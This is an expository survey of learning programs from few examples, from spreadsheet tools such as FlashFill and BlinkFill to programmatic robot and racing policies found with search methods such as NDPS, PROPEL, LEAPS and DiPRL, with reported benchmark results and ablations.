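Lau and colleagues tested SMARTedit on 30 editing tasks. They counted how many repetitions of a task someone had to demonstrate before the learned program got all the remaining ones right. Nine tasks took one demonstration and nine more took two. The average was 3.5 because a few tasks took many more. Converting an array of numbers took the most, 19, because the nineteenth repetition was the first to cross the end of a row. Three demonstrations would have been enough if the user had included that repetition earlier. One of the researchers gave the demonstrations,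 so ordinary users might need more.

Gulwani tried his prototype on more than 100 tasks from help forums and the Excel team. One round of examples was typically enough if the user began with one example for each format in the data, which usually meant one to three examples. No task took more than four rounds or ten examples.

Singh and Gulwani later tested the hand-written ranking much more strictly, and it did worse than those figures suggest. They took 175 tasks with five examples each, trained a ranking on 30% of the tasks, and tested both rankings on the rest. The hand-written ranking needed 4.17 examples on average, while the learned one needed 1.49. One such test, on 123 tasks, gave these results:

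| | Hand-written ranking | Learned ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Right after one example | 0 | 91 |
| Right after at most two | 18 | 110 |
| Not learned before all five examples were used up | 72 | 4 |

The average for the hand-written ranking is probably too low, because no task could count for more than five examples. The better ranking used the same language and the same set of programs that fit, so the gain came entirely from a better order of preference. With the better ranking, the tool usually needs one example instead of about four. These measurements support the previous section's point that two or three examples can't correct a poor ranking.

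FlashFill ignored the information in rows the user hasn't filled in. *BlinkFill* (Singh, 2016) uses it. The system finds the patterns that all the cells in a column share, then gives priority to cutting the text where the shared pattern is longest. Suppose a user wants the countries from "Mumbai, India", "Los Angeles, United States of America" and similar cells, and gives only the first answer. Every cell has a comma followed by a space, so BlinkFill starts there and gets the long country names right too.

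BlinkFill can avoid some conditionals. One user had billing codes such as "[CPT-00350" and "[CPT-11536]" and wanted to add the closing bracket where it was missing. FlashFill needs a second example and a conditional to do this. From one example, BlinkFill learns to copy everything up to the end of the number and then add a bracket, which works whether or not the code already had one.

On 207 tasks, BlinkFill needed 1.27 examples on average and FlashFill 1.53. BlinkFill needed fewer on 44 tasks and more on 6, and it was about 41 times faster on average. BlinkFill has no conditionals or loops, so Singh left out 28 other tasks that required them and disabled both features in FlashFill. However, the 207 tasks included those used to develop FlashFill's learned ranking, which should have helped FlashFill.

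*Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples* (Gulwani, Harris and Singh, 2012) extended the language with table lookups, which let programs use some of what a string means. With one table of month names and another of endings such as "st" and "nd", a program can turn "6-3-2008" into "Jun 3rd, 2008". In a test on more than 50 tasks, this version needed at most three examples per task, and only one for 70% of the tasks.

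| System | Tasks | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| SMARTedit | 30 | 3.5 on average, at most 19 |
| FlashFill prototype | over 100 | at most 10 |
| Prototype with table lookup | over 50 | one for 70% of tasks, at most 3 |
| FlashFill, hand-written ranking | 175 | 4.17 on average |
| FlashFill, learned ranking | 175 | 1.49 on average |
| FlashFill without conditionals and loops | 207 | 1.53 on average |
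| BlinkFill | 207 | 1.27 on average |

The rows of this table aren't directly comparable, since the tasks and the rules for counting differ. The tests of learned ranking checked programs against only five examples per task, so a program could count as right and still fail on the sixth row of a real spreadsheet.

### Wrong answers that look right

The main danger for users is errors they don't notice. Mayer, Soares and colleagues, in *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (2015), quote John Walkenbach, a writer of popular Excel textbooks, who called FlashFill a great concept that could also lead to "lots of bad data", because most of the results would be fine and users might not notice the exceptions.

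BlinkFill gives an example in which the user wanted to turn the address "457 5th St S, Seattle, WA 98111" into "from Seattle". The learned program found the start of the city by counting spaces from the right. This worked for most rows, but "98743 Edwards Ave, Los Angeles, CA 78911" became "from Angeles". The error doesn't cause a crash or leave a cell empty, so someone scrolling through a few thousand addresses could easily miss it.

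A program can also give the right results by relying on a coincidence in the data. Ben Zorn, a colleague of Gulwani's, wanted to count visits to web pages in a "pictures" folder. He gave examples in which the output was the number of visits for those pages and 0 for all others. The prototype gave the right results, which surprised Gulwani because the language had no token for the word "pictures". The program had identified the picture pages by the six slashes in their addresses, which no other addresses had. A page stored directly in the "pictures" folder would have had five slashes in its address, so the program would have ignored its visits.

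Since the graph holds all the programs that fit the examples, the software can look for rows where their outputs differ. Gulwani's prototype ran the whole set on every row and highlighted each cell with more than one possible output. The user could right-click on a highlighted cell and pick another answer, which became a new example. In the table of surnames above, the prototype would highlight all three new names.

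Mayer and colleagues tested two more active remedies. One showed users the learned program in English, with a list of alternatives for each part. The other displayed a question whenever a likely alternative program gave a different result on the user's own data. For example, the question might be whether an author's name should be "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards". The user clicked the right answer, and the system learned again with it as an extra example.

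The researchers gave 29 people three tasks each, one with the basic interface, one with the program view and one with the questions. The tasks involved extracting data from text files with FlashExtract, a related tool, rather than filling in columns with FlashFill. The researchers had chosen 31 values in advance that were easy to get wrong, and they counted how many of these each person missed.

| | Program view | Questions |
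|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors than with the basic interface | yes (p = 0.06) | yes (p = 0.01) |
| People who used it when available | 13 of 29 | 27 of 29 |
| Average usefulness rating, out of 7 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the feature had no effect. Neither feature made people measurably slower. Mayer and colleagues call both improvements significant, but the p-value for the program view is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Fewer than half of the participants used the program text, so it is also hard to credit the text itself for the improvement. The researchers suggest that people with this feature may simply have looked at the screen for longer and caught more mistakes. More than 50 people dropped out after starting the study, so the participants who finished may have been unusually patient.

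The evidence for asking questions is better, which makes sense because a concrete answer is probably easier for a user to judge than a program. But the software can only ask about ambiguities that its language can express. Suppose the column of names also contains "Yao Ming", whose family name is Yao. The language's tokens can't distinguish this name from "Ada Lovelace", since both are a capitalised word, a space and another capitalised word. Every program that fits the first two examples will therefore return "Ming", so the software has no reason to highlight the cell or ask about it. A user who reads "text after the last space" might remember that not everyone's family name comes last.

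## Can a controller be learned from a handful of demonstrations?

For some tasks, one to three demonstrations are now enough if people or pretrained models supply most of the other information. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, taught a robot arm four tabletop sorting and tidying tasks. From one demonstration, their system inferred the right purpose for three of the four. It then produced a successful plan in 42% of new scenes, and in 57% after three demonstrations. They say the usual neural methods need hundreds or thousands of demonstrations per task.

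### What a demonstration leaves out

Each action a driver takes affects what they see next, whereas in FlashFill a wrong answer in one row doesn't affect the next row. The simplest way to learn from a demonstration is behaviour cloning, which treats every moment as a separate example and fits a policy that maps what the demonstrator saw to what they did. A small mistake can put the car somewhere the demonstrator never went, where the policy has no examples to go by and is likely to make another mistake. Even if one mistake didn't make another more likely, a policy with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step would have only a 55% chance of getting through 60 steps.

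Demonstrators also make mistakes, and a policy can learn to rely on an irrelevant detail that happened to accompany the right action. *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) lists both among the main difficulties of learning from demonstrations.

The recording also leaves out the demonstrator's reasons. Someone who puts a mug on a coaster may care about the coaster, or may just want the mug out of the way. Checking that a program fits the recording doesn't show which. *Program Synthesis from Partial Traces* (2025) notes that for recordings of software, a program that replays the recording always fits, and the recording can omit steps that the real program has to take.

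### Inferring the purpose

Zandonati and colleagues' system searches for a Python program instead of copying the demonstrator's movements. The program takes a description of the objects in a scene and returns a task for a planner. A task can require the robot to reach some state, do several things in order, or maintain a constraint along the way. One program finds the utensils, sorts them by size and returns the task of putting each one upright in a pot. The planner chooses the grasps and movements, so the program still works when the utensils change.

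A vision-language model, which is a neural network trained on images and text, proposes candidate programs. The system scores each program E with an approximation to Bayes' rule:

P(E | demonstrations) ∝ P(E) × P(demonstration 1 | E) × P(demonstration 2 | E) × …

P(E) is how plausible the program was before the demonstrations. The other factors are the probabilities that a reasonably efficient person with purpose E would have acted as the demonstrator did. For example, a detour is evidence of an extra goal only if a more direct route was available.

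This also helps choose between programs that all fit the demonstrations. Suppose that only one in 50 of the easy ways to put a mug on a coaster keeps it upright throughout. Someone who didn't care about keeping it upright would rarely do so, so one upright demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of the program that requires an upright mug by 50, and three multiply them by 125,000. The vision-language model receives the scores and revises its candidates over several rounds.

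When the researchers removed the planner's scores, the system found the right purpose for none of the four jobs, and its success in new scenes after three demonstrations fell from 57% to 10%. The paper's headline gain is only 28 percentage points, probably because another reduced version did better than this one. On simpler simulated tasks about where to move objects, success after three demonstrations was 59% with the scores and 22% without them. When the tasks also involved counting or conditions, success was 24% with the scores and 14% without them.

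Four jobs is a small sample, and the 57% refers to plans in reconstructed scenes. The physical arm sometimes missed or dropped objects when it carried out the plans. The robot could already pick, move and place objects, so the demonstrations taught it what to do rather than how to control an arm.

### A language that suits the games

In *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies*, Silver, Allen and colleagues (2019) learned the rule for choosing actions directly, without a planner or a pretrained model. They used six games on grids of varying size, in which every action is a click on one cell. In Nim, one of the games, two players take turns clicking a matchstick in one of two columns, which removes it and everything above it. Whoever takes the last matchstick wins, and the winning strategy is to make the columns level on every turn.

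The language has five operations. A small program starts at the clicked cell, or at a cell with a certain value, and checks whether a condition holds there. It can also shift to a nearby cell before checking, or scan in one direction to find which of two conditions holds first. A policy combines the yes/no answers of these programs with "and", "or" and "not". The language can easily express the levelling move in Nim, which is a click on a matchstick that has an empty cell beside it and another matchstick diagonally below.

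The prior gives each small program a probability by multiplying the probabilities of the choices that build it. Checking an adjacent cell is about an eighth as probable as checking the clicked cell. Checking a cell two steps away in a straight line is 100 times less probable again. The learner then proceeds as follows:

1. It lists small programs from most to least probable.
2. It treats each click by the expert as a correct action, and every other possible click in the same state as incorrect. (Some of these labels are wrong, because several clicks can be equally good.)
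3. It runs the small programs on all these examples and uses a standard decision-tree method to find combinations that separate correct clicks from incorrect ones.
4. It scores each combination by its prior probability times the probability that it would produce the expert's clicks.
5. It keeps the 25 best policies and chooses actions by their weighted vote.

One click on a 10 × 10 grid therefore gives the learner 100 labelled examples, 99 of them negative. The scoring also favours strict rules, as with the upright mug, because a policy that allows four clicks in some state gives the expert's click a probability of only 1/4.

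Silver and colleagues found that five or fewer demonstrations could be enough to learn each of six games, though not necessarily any five. Two were enough for a Nim policy that won every test game, three for Stop the Fall, in which the player builds a support for a parachutist, and five for a chess checkmate. They tried ten training sets and reported the best result as well as the average, because a good teacher would pick informative demonstrations.

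An ordinary convolutional network, a type of neural network often used for images, needed 1,000 demonstrations for Nim and 5,000 for the checkmate. A version restricted to local patterns needed 100 and 500. With only a few demonstrations, the ordinary network overfit, winning all its training games but failing on new ones.

The next table shows how many of nine test games each version won after all 11 training demonstrations.

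| Version | Nim | Checkmate | Chase | Stop the Fall | Reach for the Star | Fence In |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| All policies equally probable | 9 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Prior counts small programs but ignores their complexity | 9 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Neural network combines the small programs | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The network in the last row took the outputs of 10,000 small programs as input, so good features alone were not enough. The policies' simple logical form mattered more than the exact prior, which made no difference in four of the six games.

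The approach also worked on the Atari game Breakout, after the researchers changed how the language represents actions. From one demonstration that broke three bricks, it learned a policy that broke three bricks in the same time in all ten test games. As play continued, the policy broke an average of 8.8 bricks in total. To make the search manageable, the researchers limited it to the colours of the paddle and the ball, a restriction they call a "problem-specific hack".

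### Physical units as a restriction

In robotics, much of the prior knowledge can come from physics. In *Robot Action Selection Learning via Layered Dimension Informed Program Synthesis*, Holtz, Guha and Biswas (2020) learned programs that decide when a robot should switch between existing skills, such as going to a soccer ball, intercepting it or kicking it. The learner handles each possible switch separately. It lists expressions such as the distance to the ball, then uses a constraint solver to find thresholds that agree with every example.

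The language gives each quantity three exponents, for length, time and mass. Speed is length divided by time, so its exponents are (1, −1, 0). Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents, and a program may add or compare quantities only if their exponents match. The search therefore excludes programs that, for example, add a distance to a speed.

Holtz and colleagues used 10 demonstrations for a soccer attacker and 20 each for a passing robot and an overtaking car. They compared their method with an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences. The table gives success rates in simulation.

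| Policy | Attacker | Passing robot | Overtaking car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten program that gave the demonstrations | 89% | 86% | 81% |
| Learned program | 87% | 81% | 74% |
| Learned program, no unit checks | 78% | 76% | 60% |
| LSTM, full training data | 78% | 70% | 55% |
| LSTM, same 750 examples as the learned program | 25% | 38% | – |

The attacker's ten demonstrations contained 750 examples, while the full LSTM training set had 778,408.

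The overtaking results show that the unit checks did more than shorten the search. With another filter in place, success was 74% with the checks and 60% without them, although the learner considered a similar number of expressions in each case (345 and 366). The improvement must therefore have come from which expressions the checks allowed, which makes the checks a useful inductive bias in the sense described earlier.

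The programs did worse on real robots, where the attacker's success rate fell to 50% and the passing robot's to 52%. The researchers then used ten real demonstrations to adjust the thresholds slightly, which raised the rates to 64% and 72%.

### Noisy and unlabelled demonstrations

A method that requires a program to match every example can reject the right one because of a single mistake by the demonstrator. Silver and colleagues tested this by making 20% of the expert's actions in Nim random. With the assumed error rate set to zero, the learner found no policy that fitted. With the rate set too high, it chose an overly simple policy and counted every mismatch as an error. A tiny rate worked well, even though it was far below the real 20%, because it kept the learner from discarding policies that fitted almost perfectly.

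Recordings can also lack labels. A car's log may show speed and acceleration without saying when the driver decided to brake. Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Programmatic Imitation Learning from Unlabeled and Noisy Demonstrations*, introduced PLUNDER, which infers the decisions and the program together. It starts with a policy that switches actions at random and uses this policy and the recording to sample plausible sequences of decisions. Then it searches for a program π with a high score:

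score(π) = log P(sampled decisions | π) − λ × size(π)

The constant λ sets the penalty for long programs. PLUNDER uses the new program to sample better decisions and repeats the process; it needed fewer than ten rounds on every task. Its programs have soft thresholds, so the probability of braking rises gradually as the car nears the point where it needs to stop.

Xin and colleagues generated 20 to 30 demonstrations for each of five driving and robot-arm tasks and trained on half of them. PLUNDER's programs chose the right action 95% of the time and completed the tasks in 90% of trials, better than any other method. The behaviour-cloning networks did particularly badly, which the researchers attribute to compounding errors and the small training sets.

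But PLUNDER also received the list of possible actions, useful functions such as the time needed to stop, and a model of how each action shows up in the recording. When the researchers gave a behaviour-cloning network action labels and the same model, its average log-likelihood on the recorded behaviour rose from −1.62 to −0.93, closing about half the gap to PLUNDER's −0.33.

### Adding instructions

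A demonstrator can also explain some of the reasons. Zhu and colleagues asked 34 people, most with little or no experience of AI development, to teach a car in a racing game. Half could give instructions such as "Desired speed is 70" as well as demonstrations. A language model turned the instructions into a small program with adjustable weights, and training fitted the weights to their driving. The other half taught an ordinary neural network with demonstrations alone.

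Both groups' policies had similar average speeds on the training track, 51.5 and 49.6. On ten new tracks, the policies from the group with instructions were faster by 8.1 on the same scale (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 14.4). They also used less data. The paper reports about 5,500 "demonstrations" per person for this group and 9,700 for the other, but sessions lasted around half an hour, so these are almost certainly time steps. At the game's 25 steps per second, that is about 4 minutes of driving per person for the group with instructions and 6.5 for the other.

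The researchers then tried a version in which the language model wrote the program without seeing the instructions, and another in which the instructions only determined the inputs to an ordinary network. Both did worse in every test, so the gain depended on both the instructions and the program structure. The instructions can't correct the demonstrated driving, though. If someone writes "go fast" but drives slowly, the policy learns to drive slowly.

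### Few of what?

The methods in this section differ in where the rest of the information comes from.

| Method | Demonstrations per task | Supplied by people | Supplied by pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zandonati and colleagues | 1–3 | planner, motor skills, task language | object recognition, candidate programs |
| Silver and colleagues | 5 or fewer in good cases | grid operations, prior | nothing |
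| Holtz and colleagues | 10–20 | skills, operations, units | nothing |
| Xin and colleagues | 10–15 | actions, features, model of the recordings | nothing |
| Zhu and colleagues | about 4 minutes of driving | instructions, road measurements | program structure, starting weights |

Silver, Holtz, Xin and their respective colleagues took most of their demonstrations from scripted experts, whose rules are probably easy to express in a small language. Human behaviour might fit such a language less well. But Xin and colleagues also tested two driving tasks with human demonstrations, and PLUNDER's lead over the other methods was larger on those tasks.

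None of these methods uses trial and error to increase its policy's reward. Many other programmatic policies are learned that way, but not from few examples. A search that runs 10,000 programs for 1,000 steps each needs no demonstrations but uses ten million environment steps.

The TORCS acceleration program came from a search that imitated an oracle, a neural policy that had already learned to drive. If an oracle trains for a million steps and the search then copies 1,000 of its decisions, the program has learned from 1,000 examples, but the whole process took more than a million steps. Similarly, Holtz and colleagues say that methods combining neural networks with program synthesis often still need large amounts of data.

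Examples from an oracle are also easier to get than demonstrations from a person. The search can query the oracle as often as needed in exactly the situations where the program goes wrong, which helps with compounding errors. This isn't possible when a person has given three demonstrations and is no longer available.

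## How is a good program found among the many a language allows?

Neural policies learn by following gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which the expected reward changes with each weight, so the training algorithm can adjust every weight slightly in the direction that increases the reward. The structure of a program has no gradient, so it can't be improved this way.

Karel, a simulated robot on a grid, shows why. It can move, turn, and pick up or put down markers, and it senses only the walls next to it and the markers in its own cell. Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, gave it the task of climbing a staircase until it reaches a marker. A short loop is enough:

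```
while no marker here:
    turn left
    move
    turn right
    move
```

This program earns a reward of 1. Changing "no marker" to "marker" keeps the loop from starting, so the robot stays where it is and the reward is 0. No program lies halfway between these two, so a learner has no gradient to follow.

Thresholds cause a similar problem. In the acceleration program from the first section, widening the band around the centre line has no effect until a reading falls between the old limit and the new one, when the pedal value jumps by 0.16. The pedal value changes smoothly with the gains, so gradients could help tune them, but only after another method has chosen the rest of the program. The reward also gives little information about which parts of a program are right, because a car with one badly wrong constant may crash at the first bend even if everything else in its program is correct.

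### Neurally Directed Program Search

Verma and colleagues found their racing programs with a method called Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS). For most of the search, it replaces the reward with an easier goal, which is to copy the neural oracle mentioned in the previous section. The steps are:

1. Train the oracle with deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions such as steering.
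2. Let the oracle drive one lap, and record the sensor readings and its actions.
3. List templates, which are programs that the sketch permits but with their numbers left blank. Shorter templates come first.
4. Fill in the numbers so that each program's actions are as close as possible to the oracle's.
5. Race the best imitators, and start from the one with the highest reward.
6. Let the current program drive a lap. For every situation it gets into, record what the oracle would have done there, and add these pairs to the examples.
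7. List templates with a structure similar to the current program's, fit their numbers, and pick the program closest to the oracle on all the examples so far.
8. Race the new program for a lap. If its reward is higher than before, return to step 6. Otherwise stop and keep the previous program.

The distance in steps 4 and 7 is a sum over the recorded histories h:

distance(e) = Σ ‖ e(h) − oracle(h) ‖

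This distance is measured one action at a time, so a program gets credit for each situation it handles well even if it would crash somewhere else. To minimise the distance, the researchers mainly used Bayesian optimisation, which needs no gradient. It tries a few settings, fits a statistical model to the results and uses the model to choose the next setting to try.

Step 6 deals with the compounding errors described in the previous section. The idea comes from DAgger, an imitation learning algorithm that repeatedly adds situations the learner encounters to the training data.

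### What each part contributes

Verma and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and gave each version twelve hours to find a program that could finish a race. The table shows average lap times on the two training tracks.

| Version | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural oracle | 54.27 s | 1:49.66 |
| Full NDPS | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| No "if" allowed | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
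| No oracle | 2:07.09 | none finished |
| No added situations (step 6) | none finished | none finished |
| No sketch | none finished | none finished |

On the tracks where both trained, the readable program is slower than the network, by 13% on CG-Speedway-1 and by 45% on Aalborg, the harder track.

The oracle helps a lot, but on the easier track, a search without one still found a program that finished. Copying the oracle without step 6 was worse than having no oracle. A program fitted only to good driving has no guidance once it leaves the oracle's path, whereas a search that uses the reward at least takes crashes into account.

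Without the sketch, the search also failed to reach a good program in the full policy language. The conditionals, however, made almost no difference on CG-Speedway-1 and cut about six seconds a lap on Aalborg. This fits the arithmetic in the first section, where the "if" in the Aalborg program adds only 16% of the pedal when the car is centred. Most of the sketch's benefit seems to come from its other ingredient, the PID controller.

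### The representation gap

The 45% on Aalborg may be due to the search missing a better program, or to the oracle doing things that no program in the language can do. The representation gap is the part of an oracle's behaviour that the language can't express.

On one of Shabadi and colleagues' maps, the shortest route crosses the same triangular region twice, first going right and later going left. A language that allows only one direction per region can't express this route, so no search within that language can find it. Shabadi and colleagues prove that their own language, which can express the route, contains a shortest-route program for every map of this kind that has a route, with an upper limit on the program's size.

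Giving programs memory is one way to narrow the gap. A finite state machine has several modes, each with its own way of acting, and rules for switching between them. With one mode for "first crossing" and another for "second crossing", the triangle is no longer a problem. Trivedi and colleagues describe a method by Inala and colleagues (2020) that learns such machines by imitating a teacher policy, and add that a state machine's complexity can grow with the square of the number of modes. If every mode can switch to every other, 3 modes need 6 switching rules and 10 modes need 90.

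Copying the oracle more closely doesn't always pay, though. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) describes a search that repeatedly replaces parts of its current program, using a small network as the oracle. The task was to swing a pendulum up and balance it. After four rounds, the search had a policy that worked:

torque = sin θ × cos(exp(sign(v − 1 + exp(cos θ)²)))

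Here θ is the pendulum's angle and v its angular velocity. Because "sign" returns only 1 or −1 (except when its input is exactly zero), everything after the multiplication sign comes to either −0.91 or 0.93. The search had used trigonometric functions to build the equivalent of an "if", although the language already included one. By round 56, it had found a 121-symbol program that resembled the network more closely but earned only slightly more reward.

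### PROPEL

Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, responded to the gap by keeping the oracle close to the programs. Their method, PROPEL, starts with a program π and adds a small neural correction f:

action = π(s) + λ f(s)

where s is the current state and λ is a small constant. Ordinary gradient methods train f while π stays fixed, so the mixture learns to drive better than the program alone. A search similar to NDPS then looks for a program that imitates the mixture, which the researchers call projection. The result becomes the new π, and the cycle repeats. The correction may still do things that the language can't express, but each projection has to absorb only a small change.

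They also prove a bound. If the search runs for T rounds, then

average cost of the programs − cost of the best program = O( σ √(1/T + ε) + β )

Cost is the negative of reward, σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, β their systematic error, and ε the error in each projection. The O(…) means "at most a constant times". More rounds shrink the 1/T term, and the projection errors don't accumulate from round to round. The bound is relative to the best program in the language, so it doesn't measure how far that program falls short of a network.

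The proof also assumes that the cost is convex, which means that the average of two policies never costs more than the average of their costs. This assumption easily fails in driving. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, their average may drive straight into it.

The experiments used five TORCS tracks and 25 runs per method. Each table cell gives the median of the runs' best lap times in seconds, then the share of runs that crashed.

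| Method | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten starting controller | 313 (0%) | 323 (0%) | 244 (0%) | 340 (0%) | 403 (0%) |
| Neural policy (DDPG) | 79 (24%) | 90 (28%) | 101 (40%) | crash (68%) | crash (92%) |
| NDPS | 108 (24%) | 127 (28%) | 163 (40%) | crash (68%) | crash (92%) |
| PROPEL, programs | 94 (4%) | 119 (4%) | 147 (12%) | 125 (16%) | 257 (16%) |
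| PROPEL, decision trees | 78 (4%) | 79 (4%) | 110 (16%) | 119 (24%) | 236 (36%) |

NDPS and VIPER both copy a fixed oracle, and each crashed exactly as often as its oracle on every track. An imitator can't learn to finish a track from a network that never finishes it. PROPEL crashed much less often, and its programs were also faster than NDPS's.

The medians exaggerate the difference in speed because a crash counts as an infinitely slow lap. On Aalborg, the median for NDPS is the 13th fastest of the 15 runs that finished, while the median for PROPEL is the 13th fastest of 22. PROPEL also started from a simple handwritten controller that never crashed. When Verma and colleagues started it from neural policies instead, it too failed on several tracks. Some of PROPEL's advantage over NDPS must therefore come from the starting controller.

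The last two rows give the best evidence about the representation gap. Both use PROPEL, but one searches for combinations of PID controllers and the other for decision trees, which can store a separate response for each of many small regions. On Aalborg, switching to trees cut the median from 147 seconds to 110, close to the network's 101. Most of the slowdown relative to the network on this track seems to come from the PID language rather than from a general weakness of programs.

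### Searching a learned map of programs

Trivedi and colleagues object that the racing methods need someone to design templates for each task. Their alternative, LEAPS, uses neither templates nor an oracle. It learns a space in which programs that behave alike lie close together, then searches that space for a program that earns a high reward.

To build the map, they generated 50,000 random Karel programs and trained on 35,000 of them. One neural network, the encoder, turns a program into a list of numbers, which serves as its position on the map. Another, the decoder, turns a position back into a program. Training rewards the pair for three things:

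- reproducing the text of the original program;
- producing a program that takes the same actions as the original for as long as possible;
- choosing positions from which a further network can predict the program's actions.

The last two goals matter because different texts can mean the same thing. "Repeat twice: move" and "move, move" should be neighbours.

For a new task, LEAPS searches its map of programs with the cross-entropy method, without retraining the map. It samples positions around a starting point, decodes them into programs and runs the programs. It then moves towards the positions with the highest rewards and samples again from there.

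LEAPS is limited by the random programs that shaped its map, not by how well it copies an oracle, since it has none. In the Harvester task, Karel must collect a marker from every cell, and the researchers' handwritten program for it is longer and more complex than most of the training programs. LEAPS scored 0.45 on this task, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary neural policy. It matched or beat the neural policy on the other five tasks, but scored only 0.18 on CleanHouse, where Karel must clear markers from a house with many rooms.

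### Plain local search

The case for a learned map rests on the assumption that searching it is easier than searching the programs themselves. Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, tested this assumption with hill climbing, one of the simplest search methods there is. It works as follows:

1. Generate a random program from the grammar.
2. Make up to 250 variants, each by deleting a random part of the program and growing a random replacement.
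3. If a variant earns more reward, move to it and repeat step 2.
4. If none does, start again with a new random program.

Each run could test a million programs, and each test averaged the reward over 16 starting positions. With the same budget, the researchers also ran a beam search, which keeps several good candidates at once, on the learned map. HPRL, in the table below, is a later extension of LEAPS that aims to reach programs unlike those in the training set. The maximum score is 1.

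| Task | LEAPS | HPRL | Beam search on the map | Hill climbing on programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FourCorners | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CleanHouse | 0.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DoorKey | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| OneStroke | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
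| Seeder | 0.51 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Snake | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

Hill climbing matched or beat the other methods on all ten tasks. The LEAPS and HPRL scores come from earlier papers, so the fairest comparison is with beam search, which hill climbing clearly beat on DoorKey and Snake. Hill climbing also produced each variant about 14 times faster because it doesn't run a decoder.

Carvalho and colleagues then looked for the reason. Small edits to a program preserved its behaviour about as well as small steps on the map did, so the map had no clear advantage in the property it was trained for. But when they ran hill climbing in both spaces from 10,000 starting points, the search on the map was more likely to get stuck at a mediocre program.

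In DoorKey, for example, Karel gets half the reward for picking up a marker, which opens a door, and the other half for reaching a goal behind it. None of the 10,000 searches on the map scored above 0.5. Encoding a program that scored 0.94 and then decoding it produced a different program, which scored −0.5. A search from that position found a program that scored 0.72, so good programs exist on the map but are very hard to reach.

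This is a strong result against these particular maps, and it shows that papers on learned program spaces should include plain search as a baseline. But it depends on conditions that suit plain search. Karel's simulator is fast enough to run millions of episodes, and its programs contain no numbers except repeat counts from 0 to 19. Racing programs, by contrast, need finely tuned constants, and the search without an oracle failed on the Aalborg track.

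### Blending programs so that gradients work

Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Without Oracles*, took another route and made the programs themselves smooth. Their method, π-PRL, first replaces each "if" with a weighted average. For "if b > 0 then C else E", the output is

σ(b) × C + (1 − σ(b)) × E, where σ(b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b))

The output is 99.3% C when b is 5, and half C and half E when b is 0. A small change to a threshold now changes the action only slightly, so the action has a gradient with respect to that threshold.

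Where the grammar allows several structures, such as a controller or another "if", the method also runs all of them and averages their outputs with adjustable weights. Training alternates between improving the constants and these weights, using gradients of the reward for both. The method learns from every step of an episode, whereas hill climbing uses only the total reward.

In one task, a four-legged robot called Ant has to reach one of three goals in a cross-shaped maze. The learned program has three branches, and each mixes skills such as "go up" and "go right". These skills are neural networks that Qiu and Zhu trained beforehand, so the readable program only combines them.

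The finished policy is a blend of many programs, but the user wants just one. π-PRL therefore keeps the option with the largest weight at each point, discards the others and retrains the constants. This conversion can make the policy much worse. Suppose one option steers fully left (−1) with weight 0.45 and another fully right (+1) with weight 0.55. Their blend steers at 0.10, almost straight ahead, but after the conversion the car steers fully right.

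So π-PRL has no oracle to copy, but a version of the representation gap appears again at the end, because the blend can do things that no single program in it can.

### DiPRL

Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, measured this loss and proposed a remedy, which is to make the blend settle on one program while training is still going on. Their language allows only chains of the form "if … then action, else if … then action", so a program's structure is fully determined by the length of its chain. If p_d is the weight on chains of length d, the entropy

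H = − Σ p_d ln p_d

measures how undecided the blend is. With six equally weighted lengths H is 1.79, and with all the weight on one length it is 0.

DiPRL maximises the reward while pushing H below a small target. It automatically adjusts a coefficient α that sets the strength of the push. A weak push leaves useful behaviour spread over several structures, while a strong one makes the method choose a structure before training has explored the alternatives. In tests with fixed values of α, no single value worked well on every task.

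The table shows average rewards over three runs. Its middle columns follow π-PRL through the conversion.

| Task | Neural policy | π-PRL blend | After conversion | After retraining | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −98.6 | −172.5 | −178.6 | −171.8 | −110.8 |
| DoorKey | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| HalfCheetah Hurdle | −780 | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 |
| Pusher2D | −87.1 | −82.4 | −102.7 | −80.4 | −78.6 |
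| Ant CrossMaze | −657 | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 |

(DoorKey scores here aren't comparable with those in the Karel table, since the program languages differ.)

The conversion lowered π-PRL's performance on all five tasks, and on HalfCheetah Hurdle and Ant CrossMaze retraining only partly restored it. DiPRL's final programs beat π-PRL's on every task in the table, though only slightly on Pusher2D. On Ant CrossMaze, DiPRL still performed well below the blend, so settling on one program reduces performance there even when it happens gradually.

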